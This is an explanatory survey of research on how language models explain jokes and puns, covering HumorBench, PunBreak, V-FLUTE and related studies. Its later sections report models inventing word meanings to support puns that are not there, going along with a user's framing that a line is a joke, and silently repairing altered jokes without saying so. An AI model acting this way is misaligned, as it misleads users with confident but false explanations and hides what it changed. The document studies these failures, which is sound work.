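Size is a poor guide to explanation quality when the models come from different companies, though. GPT-4o Mini scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on both kinds of Reddit joke. In the comics study, the open model Qwen2-VL 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both averaged about 4.65 out of 7, while GPT-4o averaged 5.80.

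Newer models generally did better than older ones in the same line. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52.44% of the hard elements, compared with 35.37% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models that did well on HumorBench also tended to do well on general tests. HumorBench's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.74 with their ranking on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, was 0.94 after the researchers left out OpenAI's o-series models, which had special training for the puzzles. The ARC-AGI result is not decisive because it covers only six models, and a correlation of 0.94 is what results when two rankings of six differ only in the order of one adjacent pair.

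If models get better at explaining jokes as their general ability improves, the leading models of late 2026 should score well above o3's 87.5%. This is a guess, because Narad and colleagues date their public leaderboard July 2025 and there seem to be no published HumorBench scores for 2026 models. *I See What You Did There* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both newer than o3, on puns that combine pictures and words, but it measured whether they recognised the pun, which doesn't guarantee that they could explain it fully. When prompted to expect puns, GPT-5.1 detected 93% of those based on sound, but it also reported puns in most of the items that had none. Models released in 2026 still fail on some internet memes, often because they miss the specific event or object that the picture refers to.

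### Does it help a model to reason first?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train it to do this mainly on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. The two studies seem to conflict on whether this helps with jokes.

In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, the 8B version of R1, a reasoning model, did worst of the eight models. The 70B version did reasonably well but had no advantage over the models that answered directly. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to jokes. They also suggest that R1 may reason too much about simple puns, and that a small model with low confidence in its first answer can replace it with a worse one as it keeps reasoning.

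In HumorBench, reasoning models usually did better than the models they were built from. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and number of parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 80.4% to 83.6% when it could use up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for thinking. With 499 elements, chance could move a score near 80% by about three and a half points in either direction, so DeepSeek's gain is more convincing than Claude's.

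Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models tested. HumorBench used the full R1, with 671 billion parameters. The R1 models in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* were *distilled*, meaning DeepSeek had trained much smaller Llama models to imitate R1's output. Their poor results show that imitating a reasoning model's output doesn't necessarily give a small model the same ability, but we can't infer from them how the full R1 would have done on the same jokes. The comparison at 70B isn't exact either, because the distilled model was based on Llama 3.3 and the ordinary one was Llama 3.1.

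The grading may have contributed too. Reasoning might lead a model to find more of what a joke depends on but also to invent more. HumorBench would give credit for the extra findings and not penalize the inventions, while *Comparing Apples to Oranges* would count the inventions as errors. Neither study tested this, but grading the same explanations both ways would.

Narad and colleagues also claim that training on science and mathematics alone improves a model's explanations of jokes. Their best evidence is R1-Zero, which learned to reason only on such problems and did nearly as well as R1. However, R1-Zero and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, the other model trained this way, both included their reasoning in their answers. The researchers cut every answer to its last 1,000 tokens, which is still far more than 200 words. A model that considers several readings of a caption at that length has more chances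 to mention the right one, even if it settles on another. The grader might have passed some of these answers, so I put more weight on the comparison between R1 and V3.

Larger reasoning budgets didn't always help. Qwen Plus and OpenAI's o-series models generally improved with larger ones, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse as its budget rose above 1,024 tokens. This is odd because Claude rarely came close to using its full budget, and most of its answers took only a few hundred tokens. Narad and colleagues call the result puzzling and leave it for later work.

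### Training a model to resolve the incongruity

Vural and colleagues tried to teach models to reason specifically about cartoons, using a three-stage method published in October 2026. They first train the model on about 6.3 million tokens of text, mostly transcripts and commentary about caption contests. They then train it on 5,163 worked examples that describe a cartoon, identify what is out of place, and work out which caption makes the best sense of it. DeepSeek-R1 drafted these examples, GPT-4o rewrote them, and people corrected some. Finally, they have the model choose captions and reward it for right answers, the correct format, attention to the picture and good style.

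The main tests measure whether a model chooses the right caption, not whether it can explain the joke. In the matching test, the model must pick a cartoon's real caption out of five. In the ranking test, it must pick which of two captions the public liked more.

| | Matching (chance: 20%) | Ranking (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without special expertise | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B before training | 56.0% | 55.6% |
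| Qwen2.5-VL 72B after training | 69.3% | 76.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 83.3% | 62.9% |

Matching captions to pictures has more to do with explanation, since the real caption is usually the one that makes sense of whatever is strange in the picture. The training improved the model's matching a lot but left it well behind o3. Ranking captions depends more on taste. When the two captions were closer together in the public's ranking, which made the test harder, a professional captionist agreed with the public only 40% of the time.

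Vural and colleagues' results for the 7B model don't really support their claim that the worked examples are the main source of improvement. The examples alone raised its matching score from 42.7% to 47.0%, while the rewards alone raised it to 56.7%, close to the full method's 59.7%. The combination mattered more for ranking, where the full method reached 64.4% and no version that skipped a stage got above 59%. A model can therefore become much better at finding the right caption without studying any examples of how jokes resolve.

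Asking the 32B model to reason step by step, with no extra training, raised its matching score from 46.7% to 49.3%, or to 50.7% if the prompt also contained examples. The full training brought it to 62.7%.

The study's closest test of explanation used the reasoning that the 32B model wrote while making its choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded this reasoning from 0 to 1 on points such as whether it identified the main incongruity. In the matching test, the trained model averaged 0.40. The untrained model averaged 0.34 when asked to think step by step, and 0.37 when it was also given examples. The worked examples used for training averaged 0.90, so training improved the model's reasoning but left it far below the examples. These scores come from a single model judge, and reasoning towards a choice of caption isn't the same as explaining a joke to a reader.

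Gemini also classified the mistakes the 72B model made after training, and attributed only 60 of 487 to overthinking, in which the model makes an elaborate argument for the wrong caption. In the matching test, 81 of the 92 mistakes came from misreading the picture. HumorBench avoids this problem by describing each cartoon in words. A model working from the drawings might well state fewer of the required elements.

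## How do explanations go wrong while still reading well?

Models make four main kinds of mistake when explaining genuine jokes. They may name the wrong mechanism, leave out a required element, add an invented fact or meaning to an otherwise correct explanation, or write an explanation with no real content. One explanation can combine several of these mistakes and still read well. Visible breakdowns are rare. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, the Llama models got stuck repeating themselves on fewer than 1% of jokes. The published examples come from models of 2023 to 2025, so they don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 make the same mistakes.

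### Messy eaters and absurdity

That study's joke about laundry detergent produced two kinds of failure. Tide sells detergent in small capsules, and in 2018 teenagers were daring each other online to eat them, which became known as the Tide Pod Challenge. The joke suggests that this new "teenage snack food market" raised Tide's sales enough for the company to afford a Super Bowl commercial, which is notoriously expensive. Only the larger models identified the reference to the challenge.

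GPT-4o Mini wrote that sales had gone up because "teenagers are known for being messy eaters". This is the wrong reason, but it makes sense, because messy eaters stain their clothes and stained clothes need detergent. It also accounts for the teenagers, the food and the product. Someone who had never heard of the challenge would think the joke was a mild one about laundry and wouldn't suspect that anyone had eaten the detergent.

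Llama 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced explanations that attributed the humour to "absurdity" and left out the challenge, in which teenagers really ate detergent. The joke depends on that fact. Detergent is an absurd snack, so the explanations aren't false, but they are close to empty, and a reader would probably conclude that the joke's writer had made the idea up.

GPT-4o Mini's answer is the more misleading of the two. A reader told only that something is absurd may notice that they have learned nothing and ask again, but a reader given the explanation about messy eaters has no reason to.

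### Missing elements

Omissions are harder to spot because everything in the explanation can still be true. HumorBench, the cartoon test by Narad and colleagues, has some good examples among the required elements that models missed most often.

In one cartoon, three elves sit at laptops in a workshop. The middle one looks distressed and says, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." An explanation has to say that Santa is a boss making an inappropriate advance on an employee, but none of the tested models did. Without that point, a reader might think Santa had sent a far too cheerful email.

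A score of zero is a little suspicious, though, because the grader passed an answer only if it explicitly covered the element. A model that called the email "inappropriate for the workplace" might still have failed. Narad and colleagues acknowledge that some of their elements may reflect subjective interpretations. They don't print the models' answers, so we can't tell whether the models misunderstood the elf or were too vague about what Santa had written.

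Another cartoon shows two sharks, one with a person standing on its back. That shark says, "How about some help carrying the groceries?" The person is the groceries, and 40% of the models included this in their explanations. An explanation that left it out could still correctly describe the sharks bickering over chores like a married couple, but its reader would miss that the sharks plan to eat the person.

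The snow globe cartoon requires a bigger inference. A woman in her underwear sits up in bed beside a large snow globe with a snowman inside, and says, "I think the Manhattan skyline is getting suspicious." She is having an affair with the snowman globe, and her regular partner is another snow globe, one with the Manhattan skyline in it. Only 17% of the models stated this. A reader who didn't know about the second globe could easily mistake the cartoon for a joke about the buildings outside her window watching her.

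Some of the missed elements are ordinary double meanings. In one joke, a doctor takes the pulse of a gigantic hand reaching through the doorway and tells the patient that his cholesterol is "through the roof". The phrase means "extremely high", but a patient this size would also literally go through the roof. Only 20% of the models mentioned both meanings. An explanation that gave only the first meaning would leave the reader thinking the giant is there just to look odd.

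### Inventions

A false detail in an explanation can do a little harm or a lot. GPT-4 wrongly mentioned invoices when it explained the cubicle cartoon, but this did little harm, because a reader would still get the joke and be wrong about only one thing in the picture.

Xu and colleagues give a worse example, from GPT-3.5. In the joke, a Hollywood film editor with a part-time job in a pizza parlour asks customers "whether they wanted one splice or two", which works because "splice" sounds like "slice". GPT-3.5 correctly picked out "splice" and its connection to film, but then wrongly wrote that the word can also refer to "adding toppings to a pizza".

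The invented meaning fits the sentence, since a customer might well want one topping or two. A reader who wasn't sure of the word would conclude that "splice" is pizzeria jargon, and would have no reason to think of "slice", which the explanation omits. Xu and colleagues think that once a model has settled on the wrong kind of pun, it makes up a meaning to complete the explanation.

Models also add opinions. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, some explanations called a joke "unacceptable" as if this were a fact about it. Such a judgment doesn't belong in the objective part of an explanation, even though it isn't an error about how the joke works.

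### Six ways to get a pun wrong

Xu and colleagues sort the main errors in explanations of puns into six types, with one example of each. The last column of this table shows which of the four kinds used here each example fits.

| Error type | Pun | GPT-3.5's explanation | What the pun needs | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a pun for a non-pun | "He who lends to the poor gets interest from god." | A proverb with a moral lesson and no wordplay | Two senses of "interest" | Wrong mechanism, since it denies that there is one |
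| Wrong pun word | "This looks like the fruit of the blackthorn", said Tom slowly. | "Blackthorn" means a fruit and the colour black | "Slowly" and "sloe", the blackthorn's fruit | Wrong mechanism |
| Wrong alternative word | A tent company's manager tells his crew to "canvas the entire area". | "Canvas" means tent material and going door to door | "Canvas" and "canvass" | Missing element |
| Takes a heterographic pun for a homographic one | "I've been listening to the Brandenburg Concertos", Tom barked. | "Barked" means made a dog's sound and spoke aggressively | "Barked" and "Bach", who wrote the concertos | Wrong mechanism |
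| No analysis of meaning | "All students in Helsinki go to Finnish school." | "Finnish" sounds like "finish" | "Finishing school", and what it means | Missing element |
| Invented meaning | The pizza parlour and the "splice" | "Splice" means editing film and adding toppings | "Splice" and "slice" | Invented addition |

These errors aren't equally serious. Someone who reads the explanation of "canvas" still gets the joke, because it gives both meanings and omits only the second spelling. Xu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 did understand both meanings. The human explanation they print as correct makes nearly the same mistake. It also says that "canvas" can be a verb for covering an area, and it mentions "canvassing" only in its last sentence.

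The explanation of "barked" is more misleading. It gives two real meanings of the word, but neither has anything to do with the Brandenburg Concertos. A reader who didn't know who composed them would conclude that Tom is funny because he talks like a dog. The blackthorn explanation fails in the same way. It never accounts for "slowly", so a reader would think the joke was about a colour.

Xu and colleagues don't say how common each type is. They took all six examples from GPT-3.5 because it wrote well enough to be worth studying and its errors were easy to see. None of the six types is an empty explanation, although the explanation about Helsinki comes close. The prompt may be part of the reason, because its examples of puns each named a particular word, and a model that follows them will name a word too, even if it is the wrong one.

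### Pictures and figurative meaning

The best count of error types comes from *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), which covers metaphors, similes, idioms and sarcasm as well as jokes. It introduces V-FLUTE, a dataset of 6,027 pairs of pictures and captions. The model must decide whether each picture supports or contradicts its caption, and explain why. The jokes are memes and New Yorker cartoons.

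Two annotators with a background in linguistics read explanations by three models for 95 of these pairs. They judged whether each explanation was adequate, meaning accurate, complete and concise. If it wasn't, they chose one of four errors:

- Hallucination, when the explanation misdescribes the picture. One model wrote that a sharp pencil had a blunt tip, and concluded that the picture contradicted a caption about sharpness.
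- Unsound reasoning, when the conclusion doesn't follow. A picture showed a man in a boat with a lot of money and a rising chart. The model took this as a sign of rough waters and said it supported a caption about a terrible recession.
- Incomplete reasoning, when the explanation makes sense but omits the key reason. One described two characters' hostile expressions and ignored the iceberg imagery that carried the metaphor.
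- Verbosity, when the explanation is too long.

Incomplete reasoning corresponds to a missing element, and hallucination is one way of inventing a fact. Unsound reasoning is closest to the wrong mechanism, because the model connects the picture to the caption in a way that doesn't work. None of the four categories quite matches an empty explanation, which the annotators would presumably have called incomplete.

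A November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave adequate explanations in 50.67% of the cases where both annotators agreed. The other two models were versions of LLaVA, an open model. The 7-billion-parameter version, which the researchers had trained on this task, reached 33.78%, and the 34-billion-parameter version reached 29.85%.

Half of GPT-4's errors were hallucinations, according to the chart on the conference poster by Saakyan and colleagues. For the two LLaVA models, the most common error was unsound reasoning, at 56% and 61%. The annotators rarely complained about verbosity. The larger LLaVA had more trouble with incomplete reasoning than the smaller one, possibly because it first had to write a structured list of the picture's contents. The researchers suggest that its explanations then followed this list too closely and missed the figurative meaning.

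The percentages for error types come without raw counts, but we can estimate how many explanations they cover. With at most 95 cases, the only fraction that rounds to 50.67% is 38 out of 75. That leaves about 37 inadequate explanations by GPT-4, so one explanation could change the share of hallucinations by almost three percentage points.

The results don't separate jokes from the other items in the test set. Memes and cartoons make up 41% of the set, so a random sample of 95 would include about 39 of them. Some of the explanations also defended a wrong answer about whether the picture supported the caption, which makes errors more likely than when a model only has to explain a joke.

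Another result from the same study concerns memes alone. To build the dataset, Saakyan and colleagues told GPT-4 whether each meme supported or contradicted a claim and asked it to explain why. Experts then checked the explanations for correctness and completeness, and edited about 35% of them, even though GPT-4 had been given the right answers.

### Do models fail because they can't hear?

A language model receives text as tokens, and the tokens for "peace" and "piece" don't show that the words sound the same. The model has to learn this indirectly, for example from rhymes or from what people write about pronunciation. Researchers often blame this lack of direct information about sound for the errors with heterographic puns, which play on words that sound alike but are spelled differently.

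Models sometimes claim that words sound alike when they don't, as *Comparing Apples to Oranges* reports. Some models also gave the meaning of a pun's second word without naming the word, as GPT-3.5 did with "canvass". In the element check by Xu and colleagues, the small open model Vicuna-7B gave the second word's meaning for 29% of heterographic puns but the word itself for only 21%.

These results don't prove that the lack of sound is the main problem. In a heterographic pun, the alternative word is also missing from the text, so the model has to supply it. That could be difficult even if the model had complete information about how words sound.

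*Text Is Not All You Need* (Baluja, 2024) tried to supply the missing sound by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash a text-to-speech recording of each joke along with the text. GPT-4o, which was given each pun's correct meanings, then compared Gemini's explanations with human ones. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first explanation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Gemini won.

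| What Gemini received | Heterographic puns | Homographic puns |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 47.8% | 68.9% |
| Text and recording, voice "Alloy" | 51.7% | 72.6% |
| Text and recording, voice "Onyx" | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| Text and recording, voice "Nova" | 44.6% | 71.5% |
| Recording only | 25.5% | 55.9% |

Baluja's main result uses the Alloy voice, which raised the win rate by about four points for both kinds of pun. If the recording helped by supplying the missing sound, it should have helped more with heterographic puns, because a homographic pun uses one spelling and usually one pronunciation. The results with the other two voices are stronger evidence against this explanation, because with either of them Gemini did worse on heterographic puns than it had with text alone, but still did better on homographic ones.

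Baluja found no clear evidence that the choice of voice mattered, and the differences between voices may well be due to chance. With the collection's 647 heterographic puns, chance alone could move a win rate by nearly four points in either direction, so it could also explain the improvement with the Alloy voice. The prompt that came with the recording also included an instruction to consider whether hearing the pun helped, which might have changed Gemini's explanations.

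The recording gave a small advantage in direct comparisons on two other collections. One, from the website ExplainTheJoke.com, isn't limited to puns. On that collection, Gemini's explanation with the recording won 15.4% of the time and the one without it won 12.8%, and most of the rest were ties. Baluja takes this as a sign that audio conveys more than ambiguous sounds, but the benefit may have little to do with sound in particular.

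Baluja also checked whether a recording preserves a pun's ambiguity. Another model, which can process speech, transcribed "Patience is a heavy weight", and its two most likely outputs for the last word were "weight" and "wait". So a recording can preserve both words, but this doesn't show that Gemini used them to explain the joke.

The idea that models fail because they lack sound is therefore plausible, but Baluja's experiment didn't settle it. A more direct test would give a model the pronunciation in writing. The dataset for *Comparing Apples to Oranges* includes a phonetic transcription of every joke, which the researchers added after noticing the false claims about sound. They didn't use the transcriptions in their analysis.

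### References that the joke never names

A joke about the Tide Pod Challenge doesn't work if it describes the challenge, so a model has to recognise the event from a few hints. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* suggests that many explanations of topical jokes fail at this step. A model that misses the reference still has to produce an explanation, so it relies on the joke's wording, which is how we would expect it to arrive at "messy eaters".

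The larger models' success with the detergent joke fits the idea that they store more facts about obscure events, but this is still conjecture because larger models also tend to reason better. GPT-4o Mini may have lacked information about the Tide Pod Challenge, or it may have had the information and failed to connect it to the joke. Asking it what the challenge was would help distinguish these possibilities.

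The researchers could test the idea more widely with their own data. They collected links to web pages explaining the background to each topical joke, but left these out of the analysis too. If giving a model the right page fixed most of its explanations, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If the model still talked about absurdity, it would probably be failing to connect the facts to the joke.

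HumorBench gives some reason to expect the second result, at least for stronger models, since its cultural references were no harder than average. An encyclopedia wouldn't help with the snow globe cartoon, because imagining a second globe takes no unusual knowledge. Narad and colleagues suspect that hard elements depend on unstated leaps like this or on obscure references, but they didn't test this either.

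### Misreading the scene

The effect of missing visual information has better experimental support. Loakman and colleagues describe one of the New Yorker cartoons, which shows a barbershop with a hole in the roof and a spring sticking out of a chair, captioned "He'll be back." On its own, the caption sounds like a remark about a dissatisfied customer who will return anyway. In the cartoon, the chair has launched the customer through the roof, and gravity will bring him back. A model that missed the hole could give a sensible explanation of the caption and still get the joke wrong.

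In the New Yorker study, a model's explanations were much better when it had a description of the cartoon. Saakyan and colleagues ran a similar test with the pictures themselves. They trained one copy of LLaVA on V-FLUTE with its pictures and another with a white square in place of every picture. They counted an answer as right only if its explanation was similar enough to the reference explanation. On a scale of 0 to 100, the copy trained with the pictures scored 60.7 and the other scored 53.3. The test measures similarity rather than correctness and covers metaphors as well as jokes, but it also suggests that models explain better when they have information about the picture.

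Both experiments removed visual information and found that explanations got worse without it. They did not measure how many ordinary errors come from a model misreading a picture it was given. The closest available estimate is that 50% of GPT-4's errors were hallucinations, but it comes from an old model and a small sample.

The models in HumorBench worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, so misread pictures can't explain their failures. The description of the shark cartoon says that a person is standing on the speaking shark's back, but most of the models still didn't say who the groceries were.

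## Do models explain jokes that are not there?

Language models often explain jokes that are not there. Models from 2023 to 2025 found puns in many lines that only looked like jokes, and some made up words or meanings to support the claim. Requiring the model to point to the words involved makes this less common in stronger models.

### ChatGPT and the cookie at the gym

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked the early-2023 version of ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times. Over 90% of the jokes it gave were among the same 25, all easy to find online. They then gave it each of the 25 in a new conversation and asked, "Can you explain why this joke is funny". By their count, it explained 23 correctly. That count is a little generous. For a joke in which a tomato turns red because it saw the salad dressing, they accepted the explanation that the tomato blushes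 at a nice-looking salad, which misses the pun on "dressing" as putting on clothes.

ChatGPT also produced a few jokes that don't work, including "Why did the cookie go to the gym? To get a-cookie-dized." When asked why this was funny, it answered that "a-cookie-dized" is a pun on "categorized", and that the cookie is trying to fit into a category as well as get fit. The two words don't sound much alike, and categories have nothing to do with gyms. Jentzsch and Kersting concluded that when ChatGPT couldn't find a pun, its answers didn't acknowledge this. They tested few invalid jokes, so we can't tell from their examples how often this happened.

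The question also identified the line as a joke. In a second test, the researchers asked ChatGPT more neutrally, "What kind of sentence is that", and gave it altered versions of the 25 jokes. In 19 of them, they removed only the wordplay. For example, in the joke that scientists distrust atoms because they "make up everything", the reason became "they tend to lie". ChatGPT still called 8 of the 19 jokes or puns.

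When the researchers also replaced the unhappy maths books and sick bananas with ordinary people, ChatGPT didn't call any of the 25 lines a joke, even though several still had their pun, such as one about a kid who crosses the playground "to get to the other slide". ChatGPT also recognised only 9 of 25 intact jokes once they were no longer in question-and-answer form. The wording of the question may partly explain these results, since someone who asks what kind of sentence this is might well want an answer like "declarative".

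### Four ways to break a pun

In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) ran a much larger test. They took 200 puns, half homographic and half heterographic, and made four altered versions of each by replacing the pun word. Their PunBreak dataset contains these 800 altered lines, the 200 originals and 100 unrelated sentences.

One of the original puns is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon." The pun works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on", and a long fairy tale may well contain a dragon and drag on. The table shows what replaced "dragon" and how often three of the seven models correctly rejected lines altered in the same way.

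| Replacement | The line now ends in | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense that sounds like the pun word | "brag gone" | 33% | 23% | 11% |
| Synonym of the pun word | "wyvern" | 37% | 35% | 26% |
| Random word | "tick" | 58% | 49% | 42% |
| Synonym of the alternative word | "prolong" | 59% | 52% | 35% |
| None (unrelated sentences) | | 99% | 94% | 85% |

All seven models accepted more than half of the altered lines as puns, including GPT-4o, which did best overall. With the same prompts, they all rejected more than 80% of the unrelated sentences, so they went wrong mainly when a line was close to a real pun. Six of the seven had the most trouble with the sound-alikes, and R1 accepted almost nine out of ten of these.

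Some prompts asked only for a yes or no, while others also asked for the two words behind the pun, or for the words and their meanings. The table uses the prompt that had worked best for each model in an earlier test. GPT-4o rejected far more non-puns when it had to name the words. With the same definition and examples but no request for the words, it rejected only 13% of the sound-alikes and 26% of the random words. Having to name the words also made it recognise slightly fewer genuine puns, 93% instead of 97%.

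Mistral 3, the smallest model, got worse when it had to give the words and meanings behind a pun, and reported puns in about three quarters of the unrelated sentences. Asking a weak model for evidence can lead it to make some up.

The models' confidence also gave little indication of when they had found a pun that wasn't there. Zangari and Marcuzzo looked at the probabilities that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 assigned to their answers. All three were very confident when they classified a line as a pun, and less confident when they classified it as not a pun.

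### What the invented explanations get wrong

Zangari and Marcuzzo hired five native English speakers to identify what was wrong with the models' reasons. The speakers reviewed 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In each answer, the model had accepted an altered line and given two words and two meanings. A single answer could have several faults.

| Fault | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
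|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the line supports a claimed meaning | 66 | 49 | 50 |
| The two words aren't alike in sound or spelling | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word doesn't have the claimed meaning | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two meanings are too similar | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The explanation of the "wyvern" version of the fairy-tale line had both common faults. According to the explanation, the line plays on "wyvern", a dragon-like creature, and "wizen", which means to shrivel. Both definitions are right, but nothing in the line suggests shrivelling, and the annotators saw no similarity between the two words.

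Made-up definitions were rarer. One line described a decision to take up rock climbing as "preset-pit-toes", a nonsense version of "precipitous", and Llama defined the phrase as "ready to jump or spring into action".

So looking up each word in a dictionary would not reveal the error in most of these answers. A reader would have to go back to the joke and check whether the second meaning makes sense there.

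R1 had the fewest faults per wrong answer but gave more wrong answers. With the prompt that produced these samples, it accepted about 72% of the altered lines, compared with 64% for GPT-4o.

### Old bankers never die

Some puns follow a formula, as in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." In the test set of the main pun collection that Zangari and Marcuzzo used, 173 texts contained one of six such formulas, and 171 of those were puns. A model could do well on them by recognising the formula and ignoring the rest of the text.

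A second dataset, PunnyPattern, tests for this with 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each formula. One pun is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke", and the matching non-pun replaces "a joke" with "chaotic". When GPT-4o called a line a pun, it was right 98% of the time on the main collection but only 80% on PunnyPattern. For the other models, this figure fell by 15 to 21 percentage points.

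The formulas may not be the main reason, because the models seem to have had trouble with near-puns in general, with or without a stock phrase. The non-puns in the main collection are mostly proverbs and other jokes, which are easier to tell from puns than a pun with its ending changed. JOKER, another collection, is a fairer comparison because each of its non-puns is a pun with one word replaced, and few of its lines follow a formula. The published accuracy and recall imply that GPT-4o rejected about 75% of the non-puns in PunnyPattern and 77% of those in JOKER. For R1 the figures are 55% and 51%, and for all seven models the two rates are within about five points of each other.

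The differences between the formulas are better evidence that they mislead the models. "Never die", "Doctor, Doctor" and "I used to" often led the models to identify puns that weren't there, while lines beginning "When the" did so less often.

Even a much smaller model can score well by relying on surface features. Zangari and Marcuzzo trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to detect puns in the main collection. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed puns and false alarms, was 92.5% on that collection but 64% on 128 newly gathered puns and their rewritten versions. Calling every one of those lines a pun would have scored 67%.

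### Models from late 2025

No one seems to have published a repeat of PunBreak with 2026 models. The closest test is *I See What You Did There*, the April 2026 study of puns in captioned pictures. In one picture, two pears hold hands above the caption "We make a great pear." The dataset has two non-puns for each of its 445 puns. One spells out the hidden meaning ("We make a great romantic couple"), and the other puts a random object in both the picture and the caption ("We make a great banana").

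The models first answered only yes or no. In another task, they also had to explain the pun and name its words and meanings. The table shows how often they rejected the non-puns that were made from puns on sound.

| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 35% |

Explaining seems to help a lot, but the prompt for that task also included strict rules, such as that the pun word must appear in the caption and must have two meanings or sound like another word. The yes-or-no prompt didn't define a pun, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from having to explain. GPT-5.1 also became too strict with some real puns, recognising 79% of those based on sound, down from 93%.

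The researchers also tried prompting the model to check the picture, copy the pun word exactly from the caption, and reject weak links between the two. This raised Claude's rejection rate from 35% to about 50%, and from 24% to 48% for non-puns made from double meanings. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 on the sound-based items, where GPT-5.1 had less room to improve.

Training had a larger effect. After training on both puns and non-puns, the open model Qwen3-VL 30B rejected 95% of the sound-based non-puns, up from 21%, but it recognised 73% of real puns, down from 94%.

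### Does the question put the idea in the model's head?

One possible cause is that models go along with what the user seems to believe. Someone who asks why a joke is funny has said that it is a joke. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that training on human preferences, which tends to reward agreeable answers, leads models to interpret a line as a pun even when it isn't one.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested something close to this by asking eight models to classify puns and non-puns, once with a prompt that leaned slightly towards "pun" and once with a prompt that leaned towards "non-pun". The non-puns were mostly proverbs, such as "A man's home is his castle", and jokes without wordplay. The last column of the table shows the results when a definition and six examples were added to the "pun" prompt.

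| Model | Non-puns rejected, prompt leaning "pun" | Leaning "non-pun" | Leaning "pun", with definition and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63% | 68% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini-Pro | 17% | 67% | 46% |
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 40% | 11% |

(These are the non-puns tested alongside homographic puns. The first two columns look much the same for the heterographic set.)

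The user's premise matters a great deal for some models. A slight change in the prompt's wording made Gemini-Pro four times as likely to reject a non-pun, and it still recognised 95% of the real puns. The premise matters less for GPT-4-Turbo, whose rejection rate changed by only five points. It still saw puns in about a third of the non-puns, even when the prompt leaned towards "non-pun". GPT-5.1 is in between. In the yes-or-no task with pictures, a prompt leaning towards "non-pun" raised its rejection rate from 38% to 58%.

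A tendency to agree with the user can't alone explain the PunBreak results either, because those prompts asked neutrally whether each line was a pun, and the models still accepted most of the altered lines. They might do even worse with the ordinary question, "Why is this joke funny?", but nobody seems to have compared the two questions on a large set of altered jokes.

### Do models repair the joke without saying so?

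Zangari and Marcuzzo also suggest that models may restore an altered pun to its original form and then judge the original. This fits the order of difficulty in PunBreak. "Brag gone" still sounds like "drag on" and "wyvern" still means a kind of dragon, so both are clues to the original. Random words such as "tick" give no such clue, and the models rejected more of them.

Some individual answers also look like repairs. One altered line asks whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be "worse than his octet". An octet is eight bits, usually called a byte. R1 gave the two words of the pun as "octet" and "bite", which are linked only through "byte", a word that isn't in the line. Models made a similar mistake with the captioned pictures, explaining a pun on "fan" when the caption and picture had a lamp.

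Repairing a joke is sensible if the user has misquoted it, but the user can't tell from the explanation that the model changed the joke, and so thinks the line works as written.

This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o accepted 42% of the lines with a random word, where the replacement gives no clue to the original. And "wizen" doesn't repair the original pun, which had nothing to do with shrivelling.

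### Do they remember the original?

A model could also repair a line because it has seen the original many times. Many of the puns in PunBreak come from a collection that has been public since 2017. Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the effect of memory from that of the models' other biases.

To reduce the problem, they gathered 128 new puns, some from websites and some of their own. One is "What did the buffalo say to his son? Bison." They scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how many of the pun's two words the model named, a measure they call pun pair agreement. GPT-4o averaged 1.6 on the older puns and 1.5 on the new ones. The gap was wider for R1 (1.6 and 1.3) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 1.2).

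This is what we would expect if memory helped, but the new puns might just be harder. "Bison" for "bye, son" is harder to work out than most. A model can also be right about a pun for the wrong reason. When the researchers counted only the new puns that GPT-4o had recognised, its average score was still 1.5, or one wrong word for every two puns.

Models don't seem to need to have memorized a particular joke to raise a false alarm. The captioned pictures were new, yet the models reported puns in most of the altered ones when they answered yes or no. They may have memorized the ordinary phrase behind the caption, such as "a big fan of yours", which would be enough to suggest the missing word. ChatGPT's answer about the cookie at the gym is harder to attribute to memorization, because there was no original to memorize.

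A cleaner test would use new, unpublished puns. If models accepted altered versions of these as often as altered versions of famous puns, memory would be a minor factor.

### Are the altered lines really not jokes?

Some of the altered lines are arguably still jokes. A programmer might well laugh at the dog with the octet. Another line says that a circus lion won't eat clowns "because they taste humorous", where the original had "funny". It's a worse joke, but a reader can still recognize the intended pun, and it seems harsh to count a model as wrong for recognizing it too.

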